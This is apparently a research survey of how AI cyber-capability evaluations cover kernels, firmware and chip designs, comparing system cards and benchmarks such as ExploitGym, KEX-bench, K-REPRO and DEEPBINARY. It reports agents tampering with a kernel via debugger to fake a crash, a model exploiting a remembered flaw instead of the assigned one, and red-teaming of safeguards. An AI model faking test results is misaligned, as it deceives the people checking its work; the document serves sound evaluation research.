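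Product certification is an older example of tests that are weak but not few in number. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as routers, laboratories must test every requirement that the manufacturer claims to meet. In *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, Patel (2026), drawing partly on his own work in one such laboratory between 2019 and 2021, found that "coverage quietly thins where the work is hardest". Testing how a device accepts a secure connection is routine because the tester's own computer starts it, but testing how the device starts one may require copying tools onto the device. Some failures can't be triggered from outside at all, so the laboratory tests a modified version from the manufacturer. Patel attributes these problems mostly to product designs that are hard to test, not to a lack of skilled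 evaluators, and he has no figures on how often each problem occurs.

### Whether people mistake a weak test for safety

If a model hasn't been tested on a task, there is no evidence about whether it can do it. A test with only a few tasks gives weak evidence. For example, a model that could break into one in five firmware targets would have a 33% chance of failing every task in a five-task test, and about a 1% chance in a 20-task test. Readers need to know how many tasks a test included and how well the testers equipped the model.

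Patel describes how such details get lost in certification. Buyers see a certificate that the product passed, but the laboratory's full report stays unpublished, so they can assume that every requirement was tested equally thoroughly. A single risk rating for an AI model could mislead in the same way if it combined results from 40 web tasks and five firmware tasks.

Developers do publish some of the limitations of their tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework to one of its models, lists limited benchmark coverage, basic tools and unrealistic targets, and still concludes that the cyber risk is "moderate". It bases that conclusion on the model doing about as well as other open-source models or worse, not on treating untested abilities as absent. However, a reader who saw only the rating wouldn't know what the tests had left out. The evidence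 for the last premise is therefore weak. It shows how a misreading could happen, but none of these cases shows a developer releasing a model because nobody had tested it on firmware.

### Other reasons for thin coverage

Low-level systems could be poorly tested for reasons other than a shortage of specialists, such as closed source code. Luo and colleagues' agents give up on a vulnerability when the software is proprietary or the source is missing. If closed code were the main obstacle, evaluators would test open-source bootloaders and router systems about as often as other open-source software. If they tested them less often, a shortage would be a more likely explanation. The many Linux kernel tasks don't settle the question, because Linux has both open code and a large archive of verified bugs. The Windows tasks in KEX-bench show that closed code can be tested, but testing it takes more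 of a specialist's time.

Some tests may be missing because the equipment is too expensive, especially for chips or industrial devices. If so, systems that can be tested without equipment should be well covered. Some of the successful runs in He and colleagues' study, for example, used a version of MikroTik's router software that starts in an emulator, with no physical router. If evaluators neglect even systems like this one, the price of hardware can't be the reason. A more direct check would be to give a laboratory the devices without new staff and see whether it builds more tests.

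Short testing periods should affect all slow tests, including long attacks on ordinary company networks. They should matter much less for academic benchmarks, which don't have to be finished before a model's release. If academic benchmarks also contain few firmware tasks, deadlines are a poor explanation for their scarcity. One could also compare what the same evaluator tested when given three days with what it tested when given four weeks.

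Evaluators may believe that other attacks do more damage. Rodriguez and colleagues gave priority to the attacks they judged most harmful and most likely. They concluded that evaluators neglected stages of an attack such as avoiding detection, but already paid much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers consult lists of common threats, including one devoted to web applications. Written threat models, which set out who might attack what and how, would help to distinguish this explanation from a shortage. An evaluator's priorities explain the gap if it employs firmware specialists and still ranks firmware attacks low. If it ranks them high but has no tests for them, a practical obstacle is preventing the testing.

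Finally, developers may have tests that they keep secret, in which case published benchmarks would understate how much they test. OpenAI recommends private or newly made tasks because a model may have seen public ones during training, and Rodriguez and colleagues used new challenges for the same reason. Without revealing any task, developers could state how many they have for each kind of system and how many specialist hours each took to build. If they have many for firmware, the gap is only in what outsiders can see. The shortage explanation would gain support if they have few and each took a long time to build, particularly if the number rose after a developer hired specialists and changed nothing else.

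## What published evaluations test and leave out

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the safety tests it ran. Large developers include their cyber tests, so a reader can count how many involve kernels, firmware or chip designs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported testing their newest models on operating-system kernels. OpenAI's tests also included some firmware, but neither company described a test on a chip design.

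The two documents are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky requests, and only vetted users can use Mythos. Anthropic released new versions on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Either company may have added or dropped tests after September.

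### Which systems the tests cover

The table lists the capability tests in the two September cards, plus a December test by the UK AI Security Institute. Irregular is a security lab that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

| Evaluation | Run by | Target | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic, OpenAI | V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | 41 | Automatic verifier |
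| ExploitGym | Anthropic, OpenAI | 502 ordinary programs, 181 V8, 186 Linux kernel | 869 | Automatic verifier, then an AI judge |
| OSS-Fuzz | Anthropic | Open-source projects | about 830 | Five-step scale |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | Firefox's JavaScript engine | 50 | Three-step scale |
| SEC-bench Pro | OpenAI | The Chrome and Firefox engines | 183 | Automatic verifier and an AI agent |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Compiled programs, including some firmware | 262 | Six objectives per task |
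| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Software that runs code, reads files or filters traffic | 22 | Automatic verifier |
| Expert-led tests | OpenAI | A browser and an operating-system kernel | 2 described | OpenAI's own experts |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | "Real software and hardware" | 226 | Not stated |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Long attacks with many steps | 10 | Not stated |
| Atomic Challenges | Irregular | Single skills, such as avoiding detection | 22 | Not stated |
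| Zero Energy | AI Security Institute | A simulated company network | 1 | Not stated |

All the automated kernel testing that Anthropic and OpenAI describe comes from the same 186 ExploitGym tasks, so any gap in those tasks would affect both companies' testing. The tasks make up about 10% of the roughly 1,790 tasks in Anthropic's four tests and about 14% of the 1,377 tasks in OpenAI's automated tests, not counting an updated version of ExploitBench whose size OpenAI doesn't give.

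OpenAI uses about twice as many tasks for browser engines as for the kernel, 405 of the 1,377. This is a reasonable priority, since V8 also runs inside Edge, Slack and many web servers, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They counted 898 tasks in ExploitGym in May, so the benchmark has shrunk a little since then, and kernel tasks have fallen from 193 to 186.

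The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a company network whose design had been through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The model had the advantages of disabled safeguards, no security team watching, and a head start from a set-up error.

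Tests like Zero Energy provide little evidence about a model's skill with low-level systems because the attacker chooses the route. If a model gets in with a stolen password, the result doesn't show whether it can work with kernels or firmware. Twelve attempts on one network are also closer to a test of one task than of twelve different tasks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an earlier set of Google DeepMind's tests. The set included three groups of capture-the-flag exercises, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, and eight challenges from the benchmark by Rodriguez and colleagues. Those eight measured four skills: gathering information about a target, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Google's categories cover only skill and difficulty, so they don't show whether any exercise involved a kernel or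 firmware. This description dates from November 2025, before Gemini 4, and Google's current tests may be quite different.

The cards name several outside organizations but not the specialties of the people who did the work. The three firms Anthropic named all tested whether Fable's safeguards could be defeated. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, partly on 24 scenarios that each contained a single file of vulnerable code. These tests measure how well the safeguards block requests, not what the model could do to a router without them. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5 included CyScenarioBench and testing by the AI Security Institute on simulated networks. The cyber section of the September card has neither, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

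### How Anthropic's four tests work

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 flaws in V8 that Google had already fixed. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw. A verifier then checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run any code the attacker wants. It repeats the harder checks with V8's memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address from an earlier run.

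Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but the two numbers aren't comparable because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded, whereas Anthropic counted every run. OpenAI also thinks its score may be too high because the model had learned about old V8 flaws in training. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled from training.

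In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a vulnerability itself, rather than start from one it is given, and develop it as far as it can. The test uses about 830 entry points, which are places where a fuzzer feeds input into a program, from 228 projects in Google's public testing service. A crash scores 0.2 points, and taking control of the program scores 1.0. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Anthropic's two previous models, but it reached the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 and 4 for those models. Anthropic doesn't list the 228 projects, so a few of them could be low-level software.

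Firefox 147 tests whether a model can choose a promising bug and exploit it. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that an older Claude model found in that version of Firefox. It must identify the useful crashes and build an exploit that copies a secret file. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. The test leaves out the sandbox, which separates the browser's engine from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

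ExploitGym is the only one of the four with a known set of kernel tasks. The model receives a vulnerable program or kernel and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use the flaw to run unauthorized code and read a secret. An AI judge checks whether the model used the intended flaw or found another way in. When Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it obtained 226 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them.

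The benchmark's developers checked their judging method against attempts that experts had reviewed. In Anthropic's September results, however, each model judged its own attempts. A model that gets a kernel bug wrong when attacking may make the same mistake when judging. Automatic grading saves specialists from reading every attempt, but they would still need to read a sample, especially for kernels.

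Both companies each report a single ExploitGym score for the whole benchmark. A model could fail all 186 kernel tasks and still score 79%. Publishing separate scores for each kind of target would take the companies no extra effort and would be much more useful to readers interested in kernels.

### Where low-level systems appear in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's strongest evidence about kernels comes from a test with no prepared tasks. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a hardened operating-system kernel (one with extra protections switched on) and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts watched for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Within 12 hours, the model had found several new vulnerabilities and used one to go from an ordinary account to full control of the system.

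In this kind of test, specialists don't need to collect old bugs or design tasks, because the model works on the real product and either gains control or doesn't. Their job is instead to confirm the result, which can be just as demanding. In a parallel test on a browser, GPT-6 Astra succeeded after 29 hours. Experts determined only afterward that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. Without people who knew the browser well, OpenAI might have reported the first result as a break-in to the public release.

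The same method would be harder to use on firmware, because OpenAI gave the model the source code and a ready-to-run copy of each target, but outside testers often have neither for a router.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs and cover network protocols, file formats, malware removal and firmware. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts at each, which suggests that current models can read compiled firmware.

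The benchmark doesn't test breaking into a device, though. A model can understand a program perfectly and still find no exploitable flaw in it. The number of tasks also overstates the number of different programs, because many tasks use the same program with a different programming language, compiler settings or protections. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 19 are firmware, but if the four areas had equal shares, about five would be. Even if a model succeeded on all five, its true success rate on similar firmware could be as low as 55%, by the same reasoning that gave an upper bound of 45% for five failures.

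Irregular's FrontierCyber may contain the most relevant tests, but the published description is short. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Its successes included finding new vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. None of these successes was against a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. The description mentions hardware, but OpenAI doesn't say how many challenges involved it, or whether the phone attacks went through an app, the kernel or the firmware.

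### Why developers chose these targets

Developers rarely explain why they left something out. The most direct statement is in Anthropic's April 2026 post about Claude Mythos Preview, which gives four reasons for concentrating on memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or change memory it shouldn't. First, much critical software, including operating systems and browsers, is written in languages that allow these errors. Second, experts have already searched that software so thoroughly that any remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test. Third, existing tools can confirm such a bug automatically. Fourth, Anthropic's researchers had long experience with this kind of bug, so they could check the model's findings faster.

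The last reason supports the shortage argument because it shows that a developer chose what to test partly based on what its staff already knew. Automatic confirmation also fits the argument, because it reduces the hours experts spend on each finding. But the other two reasons would apply just as much to a company with plenty of specialists of every kind.

Anthropic was also explaining its choice of a type of bug, not a layer of the computer. Kernels and most firmware are written in the same languages as browsers and have the same memory errors, so the choice doesn't rule them out. It probably does make firmware harder to include, because the usual tools for confirming memory errors rebuild the program with extra checks, which requires source code that testers may not have. The choice is even less likely to cover mistakes in chip designs, because many of them don't involve software memory.

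Some omissions have simpler explanations than a shortage of specialists. OpenAI used the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, which covers only browser engines, although the latest version also has Linux tasks. Somebody had already built those tasks, so a lack of specialists to write them can't have been the obstacle. OpenAI may have wanted scores it could compare with those in its previous system card, which used the same benchmark.

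One of the three catastrophic scenarios OpenAI lists is the disruption of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Many of these are embedded devices with their own firmware, yet the card describes no test on one. Because OpenAI ranks this risk so highly, a practical obstacle is a more likely reason for having no test than a lack of interest. That obstacle could be a lack of specialists, but it could equally be the price of the equipment or the danger of experimenting on it. FrontierCyber could also include such devices without OpenAI saying so.

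The availability of ready-made material explains more of what evaluations test and leave out than any stated motive. ExploitBench uses a public list of V8 exploits, Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test uses Google's testing service, and ExploitGym's kernel tasks came from public archives. Firmware evaluators have no such archive.

### Time, access, cost and outdated tests

Outside testers have complained of short deadlines and capped access, and developers can also be rushed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had decided the night before that it couldn't rule out its most serious level of cyber risk for GPT-6 Astra. It based this decision on internal results from "the past few days" and on expert assessments. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

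Testers can run many of these tests in a few days if the tests already exist. The kernel test took 12 hours, and the fastest Zero Energy run took less than six. Testers can prepare firmware tests between releases, so deadlines alone don't explain the lack of them.

Usage caps matter most for the open-ended tests. In OpenAI's kernel test, GPT-6 Astra could run up to 64 copies at once. An outside team with capped access couldn't repeat that, however many kernel experts it had, and might underestimate the model.

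Safeguards create another access problem, which affects firmware more than most targets. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers do that work more often than defenders do. Most firmware is available only in compiled form. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. An independent researcher who used the public service to test Fable's skill with firmware would therefore mostly measure the older model's skill. To test the newer model, the researcher would need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

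The cost of computing varies too much between tests to explain the pattern by itself. The fastest Zero Energy run cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9. A full pass through ExploitGym is much larger and could take up to 5,214 hours with a six-hour limit for each task, although testers can run many tasks in parallel. Companies still pay to run these large benchmarks.

Tests are also becoming saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high to be distinguished. Anthropic has dropped the CyberGym benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag exercises. The replacements are saturating quickly too. In May 2026, Mythos Preview could fully exploit 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and by September GPT-6 Astra had the maximum score. Saturation can hide real differences. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked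 similar on older benchmarks, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Saturation increases the demand for specialists because someone has to write harder tests. Cheng and colleagues ask for "realistic and difficult tasks built by people with deep domain expertise", covering more kinds of flaws and targets. The work varies by target. OpenAI refreshed ExploitBench with V8 flaws disclosed between June and August and reported results in its September card. This was quick because new V8 flaws are regularly made public with their fixes. An evaluator refreshing a firmware test every three months would have to confirm each new flaw largely by hand or buy zero-days at high prices.

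Saturation can also push testing towards low-level systems, because once models can solve nearly every prepared exercise, a real kernel is one of the few targets from which testers can still learn something. OpenAI replaced its older evaluations with a set that included an expert-led kernel test, so kernels may get more attention as models improve, even if the number of specialists stays the same.

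### Tests that the public can't see

The number of published tests is only a minimum, because governments may also be testing low-level systems in secret. US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. A government that worries about attacks on power plants or military equipment has good reason to include firmware in its tests and to keep the details secret.

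Companies also hold back part of what they know. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the kernel in its expert-led tests because some systems might still be unpatched. It says its internal report on safeguards contains details that could help attackers. Some results also appear in separate documents. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber, a model trained for security work and announced in November, has its own system card.

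The count also can't show why a test is missing. A breakdown of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges by type of system would at least show whether OpenAI lacks the tests that seem to be missing or just doesn't report them.

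## Benchmarks on operating-system kernels

Academic benchmarks include much of what the developers' system cards leave out, such as which kernel flaws the tests used, what counted as success and how each model did. KEX-bench, published in September 2026, tests whether models can exploit publicly known kernel flaws. Other recent benchmarks test whether AI can reproduce a flaw from its fix, repair a crash or find previously unknown flaws.

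### KEX-bench: from a known flaw to control

Jang and colleagues built 45 tasks by hand. For each one, they gave the model a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the effect to achieve. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks without a proof of concept, and 31 of the 45 with one.

| Model | Linux, without | Windows, without | Linux, with | Windows, with |
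|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 23 of 25 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crash doesn't count as success because it may do nothing for the attacker beyond restarting the computer. To take over a machine, an attacker has to make the kernel do something specific, such as reveal a hidden value or store a chosen value in a chosen place. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a fault in the kernel on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks and GPT-5.4 did so on 17. A simple verifier that checked only for crashes would have made the two models look similar, but GPT-5.4 solved only about a third as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

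The agent program, which passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results, also made a large difference. Given a proof of concept, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, with the same instructions, tools and call limit. On the ten tasks solved only in Claude Code, the model tried to run code more than three times as often in OpenCode, but it submitted a result to the verifier on only five of them. An evaluator who had tried only OpenCode might have blamed the model for a weakness in the set-up.

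### Why the Windows scores are lower

Opus 4.6 solved more than half of the Linux tasks without help and almost none of the Windows ones, but this doesn't show that Windows is harder to attack. All 20 Windows tasks require the model to write a chosen value to a chosen place in kernel memory, and none of the Linux tasks do. The Linux tasks require it to find out where the kernel is in memory, redirect the kernel's execution, or read or overwrite a piece of memory that the verifier monitors. The two sets of tasks also differed in source code access, tools and call limits, and any of these differences could account for the gap. To separate them, someone would have to build tasks that require the same effect on both systems and give the model the same kind of access to each.

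Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a fault in only 5 of the 20 Windows tasks, so it usually failed before it could try to gain control. This is consistent with closed-source code making flaws harder to reach, but doesn't prove it.

### How much the scores vary

Jang and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4 runs with a proof of concept five times, and its scores ranged from 8 to 13 on Linux and from 3 to 6 on Windows. Its original Windows score of 7 was higher than any of the repeats, although the repeats used revised instructions. Differences of two or three tasks are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Nobody repeated the Opus 4.6 runs, so its score of 14 out of 25 could also have been unusually high or low by chance.

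Repetition helped GPT-5.4 much more on Linux than on Windows. Over the five repeats, the number of tasks it solved at least once rose to 21 of 25 on Linux but only 7 of 20 on Windows.

More tool calls may help with some Windows tasks. When Jang and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on five Windows tasks it had failed, raising the limit from 300 calls to 600, the model solved one of them, on call 317. They had also told it to be more persistent, so the higher limit may not have been the only reason.

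The scores may partly reflect what the models memorized in training. Of the 40 vulnerabilities, only 3 became public after the training cut-off of at least one tested model whose cut-off is known, and only 1 became public after Opus 4.6's. The verifier's random values stop a model from copying an old answer exactly, but a model trained on an expert's account of a flaw still has an advantage.

### K-REPRO: reproducing a flaw from its patch

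When Linux developers publish a security patch, anyone can study it to work out what flaw it fixes. Attackers do this to exploit devices that haven't yet received the fix, and defenders do it to find out which of their systems are vulnerable. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., February 2026) used a system called K-REPRO to test whether AI agents could do the same.

K-REPRO starts from a patch and builds the kernel as it was just before the fix. The agent reads the code, writes a test program, runs it in a virtual machine and revises it based on the result. It has a debugger but no internet access, and up to ten hours per flaw. A crash counts as success because the benchmark tests whether the agent can trigger the flaw, not whether it can exploit it.

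The 100 flaws came from Google's kernelCTF program, so human researchers had already shown that each one was exploitable. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the stronger of the two models tested, reproduced 56 of them in the first run and 52 in the second. It reproduced 18 flaws in only one of the two runs, so its results on individual flaws varied more than the totals did. Pu and colleagues then kept retrying the flaws it had reproduced in neither run, which brought the total to 64 before further attempts stopped helping. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average.

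Flaws that depend on timing, where two operations must overlap in a particular way, were much harder to reproduce. The model reproduced 7 of 24 of these in its first run, compared with 49 of the other 76. Without the developers' messages describing each patch, its score fell from 56% to 39%, while removing the debugger lowered it by only one percentage point. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that the agents never reproduced under any conditions. In 8 of them, the agent had misunderstood the cause, which better tools alone probably wouldn't have fixed.

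Memorization seems to explain little of the result. The model reproduced 59% of the flaws patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

K-REPRO also did better than SyzDirect, a fuzzer that aims its input at the code a patch has changed. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of the 100 flaws in SyzDirect's test set, and K-REPRO reproduced 57 of them with one run each. SyzDirect had reproduced 42 of the original 100 with ten runs each. K-REPRO would still be ahead if the 15 missing flaws counted as failures. Its successful reproductions took 17 minutes on average, compared with almost 12 hours for SyzDirect's.

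Experts still had to check the results. In four cases, an agent used the debugger to tamper with the running kernel and fake a crash. Pu and colleagues found these by reading the logs, counted them as failures and added rules to their automatic checker to catch the same trick in other runs. They also confirmed by hand that the stronger model's first-run crashes came from the right flaws, because the checker accepted any kernel crash.

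A high score on K-REPRO's flaws may not carry over to bugs that need a particular setup. In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out that systems such as K-REPRO assume a largely fixed environment, while many kernel bugs appear only with particular settings, devices or disk images. Their own system, ReproCue, has one agent write the test program while another adapts the kernel and the virtual machine. It also follows a procedure for each subsystem that it has learned from reproducing old bugs. These procedures contain some of the practical knowledge a subsystem specialist would have, such as which settings to switch on before the test can run. Given 100 bug reports written by an AI reviewer, ReproCue produced working proofs of concept for 49, compared with 10 for an earlier AI agent.

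### Finding unknown flaws in Windows

DEEPBINARY, published in November 2026 by a team that includes some of KEX-bench's authors, uses no prepared flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 12 compiled components of the Windows kernel, without source code or any hint of where the bugs might be. For each bug, the agent had to supply a program that crashes the kernel and an explanation of the cause.

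OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 different bugs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56, and the five other models found between 4 and 25 each. Across all the experiments, 146 distinct bugs still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the agents had studied, so Microsoft had apparently not fixed them. These results are hard to compare with KEX-bench's low Windows scores because DEEPBINARY requires only a crash. The benchmark's grader put 82 of the 146 bugs in its lowest category, for crashes that give an attacker nothing further, and 21 in the two categories for bugs that could let an attacker run code or gain control.

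Microsoft's updates from January to September 2026 fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the version that the agents had studied, and the seven models together found bugs that matched only 58 of them. About three quarters of the models' findings were in three components that read the contents of disks, so a high total doesn't mean that a model can search every part of the kernel equally well.

Tools also affected these results. GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer bugs without the disassembler server, which translates machine code into a more readable form, and 37% fewer without the names of the kernel's functions and data. Runs with commercial disassemblers found about a fifth more bugs than runs with the free one, but that difference could be due to chance.

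Grading open-ended work normally takes a specialist, because no list of correct answers exists. Kim and colleagues gave most of this job to GPT-6 Sol. The system first reruns each crash on fresh virtual machines, then the model decides whether the explanation is right, whether the bug is new and how serious it is. In trials, the model rejected all 30 explanations that the team had falsified and recognized all 48 duplicates. Human reviewers changed about 5% of its 1,226 verdicts in the experiments, mostly on severity or duplicates. GPT-6 Sol was both the grader and the top scorer, which could have biased the result, but Claude Opus 5 almost always reached the same verdicts in the trials. The trials didn't test whether the grader can distinguish different bugs that crash in similar ways.

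### Which parts of the kernel the tasks cover

These benchmarks concentrate on a few parts of the kernels they test. Of KEX-bench's 20 Linux vulnerabilities, 12 are in networking code, 4 are in BPF, and none is in a hardware driver. In K-REPRO's main set of 100 flaws, 84 are in networking code and 7 in BPF. Both sets draw on Google's kernelCTF, where researchers look for flaws that an ordinary user can exploit, and these subsystems are well-known places to find them. The components in DEEPBINARY all work without special hardware, because Kim and colleagues needed to rerun every crash on a fresh virtual machine.

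These benchmarks therefore barely test drivers for particular chips, though many of the subsystems that have lost their maintainers are such drivers. A model's score on networking flaws is weak evidence of how it would perform on a Wi-Fi chip's driver, which can only be tested with the device or a convincing imitation of it. A shortage of specialists could explain this gap, but so could the simpler fact that virtual machines are cheaper than hardware.

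### What delay does to a specialist benchmark

The strongest model tested in KEX-bench, Opus 4.6, was seven months old when the benchmark appeared. Anthropic had since announced Claude Mythos Preview and released Claude Opus 5. OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra, which could develop exploits against hardened browsers and operating systems, according to InfoQ (2026). Taking 1 of 20 as the state of the art in September would have meant badly underestimating the models then available. *KernelDiag* (July 2026), a system for diagnosing kernel crashes, used an even older default model, DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024.

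Test results can change within a few months. When the AI Security Institute ran three OpenAI models on its Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, broke in 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. A paper that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have been misleading by the time anyone read it, even though its results were accurate when the experiment was run.

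Developers can't wait for published scores before making release decisions. OpenAI decided in August to delay GPT-6 Astra after its own safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and KEX-bench came out too late to affect that decision. KEX-bench's scores are still useful as a minimum, since later models will probably do at least as well with the same tools.

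A developer can also run the tasks on a new model before release. This matters more than the published scores, which, as they age, probably understate what current models can do. KEX-bench's code is public and its grading is automatic, so running the tasks takes far less specialist time than building them did. But the team can't share the Windows images under Microsoft's license, so each user has to build the Windows half of the benchmark from scripts. All 40 vulnerabilities were public before GPT-6 Sol's training data ended in April 2026, so a newer model might do well partly because it remembers them, and its score may overstate what it can do.

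Researchers have found two ways to reduce the delay. One is to share a benchmark before publishing it. Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments in September and published in November, by which time OpenAI had used DEEPBINARY in its release of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also supported the work with a grant, so less well-connected academics may find early sharing harder.

Benchmarks can also be updated automatically. Live-kBench, described in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), collects new Linux crashes from syzbot every week, discards those it can't reproduce and asks AI agents to repair the rest. Its first edition had 534 crashes. Fresh tasks matter because the agents' patches matched the developers' own up to 25% more often on bugs fixed before the model's training data ended than on bugs fixed later. But this approach only works where a program can both supply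 the bugs and grade the repairs. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, while only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fixes. The true share of good repairs is probably in between, since a patch can stop a crash by breaking something else, and a correct patch can look quite different from the official one. Measuring it would take people who know each subsystem.

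It isn't clear how much of KEX-bench's delay came from a lack of specialists. Building 45 tasks by hand takes time, but so do running 11 combinations of model and agent program and getting a paper through review. DEEPBINARY's shorter delay suggests that avoiding hand-built tasks saves time, though the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How much specialist time AI could save

In Jang and colleagues' task-building study, Opus 4.6 matched 9 of the 20 human-built entries and added 7 valid ones. It did best on the simpler goals, matching 7 of the 12 entries that involve locating the kernel in memory or redirecting it, but only 2 of the 8 that involve reading or overwriting a monitored piece of memory.

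The agent had a lot of help, since the exploits it started from were all in a uniform format and the team had already built the verifiers. Its main weakness was that it didn't compare how much work the possible goals would take. Jang and colleagues suggest making the agent list and score every candidate goal before it starts, which a newer model might do well.

The figures are for entries, not hours, but a made-up example gives a sense of the possible saving. If an expert needs 10 hours per entry, the 20 human-built entries take 200 hours, and the agent's nine matches would save 90 of those hours. Checking all 16 of the agent's entries at 2 hours each would take 32 hours, leaving a net saving of 58 hours, or 29%, plus seven extra tasks. The saving would disappear if checking an entry took more than about five and a half hours.

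The agent started from an archive of exploits and an existing verifier, and it would have less to work with on a driver or piece of firmware that lacks both. It is therefore likely to save the least expert time where specialists are hardest to find. An open-ended benchmark like DEEPBINARY avoids much of this work because it needs no prepared exploits, but it still required expert time. Kim and colleagues manually reviewed the record of every known Windows vulnerability in their reference set and manually matched 138 of the models' findings to the updates that had blocked them.

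## Benchmarks on chip designs and firmware

A chip design is easier to test than most firmware. Until a factory makes the chip, the design is only code, and free simulators can show how the circuit would behave. AI agents have therefore been able to build a whole benchmark of chip flaws with little human labor. Firmware studies still depend on people to review results by hand or get a device's software running.

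### How AI agents built SecRTL-Bench

*SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 flaws that six AI agents inserted into 270 open-source chip components, such as processor cores and encryption units. The components come from eight public projects. The flaws cover 31 types of security weakness from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The flawed designs average 17 files and about 3,800 lines of code, and the largest has nearly 47,000 lines.

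First, an agent reads a component and lists what needs protection, such as a register that holds a key. A second agent picks a type of weakness that could occur there and writes a "security contract", a rule about what the component must never allow. A third agent writes tests for the rule and for the component's normal functions. These tests must pass on the original design and catch some deliberate violations. The system then freezes the tests, so no agent can later adjust them to suit a particular flaw or repair.

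A fourth agent inserts the flaw only after that. The system simulates the original and the altered design with the same tests. It keeps the flaw if the original obeys the rule, the altered design breaks it, and everything else still works. A fifth agent has to repair the design without seeing the original or the inserted change, and the frozen tests check the repair. When a step fails, the sixth agent works out why, and a control program sends the job back to the right stage.

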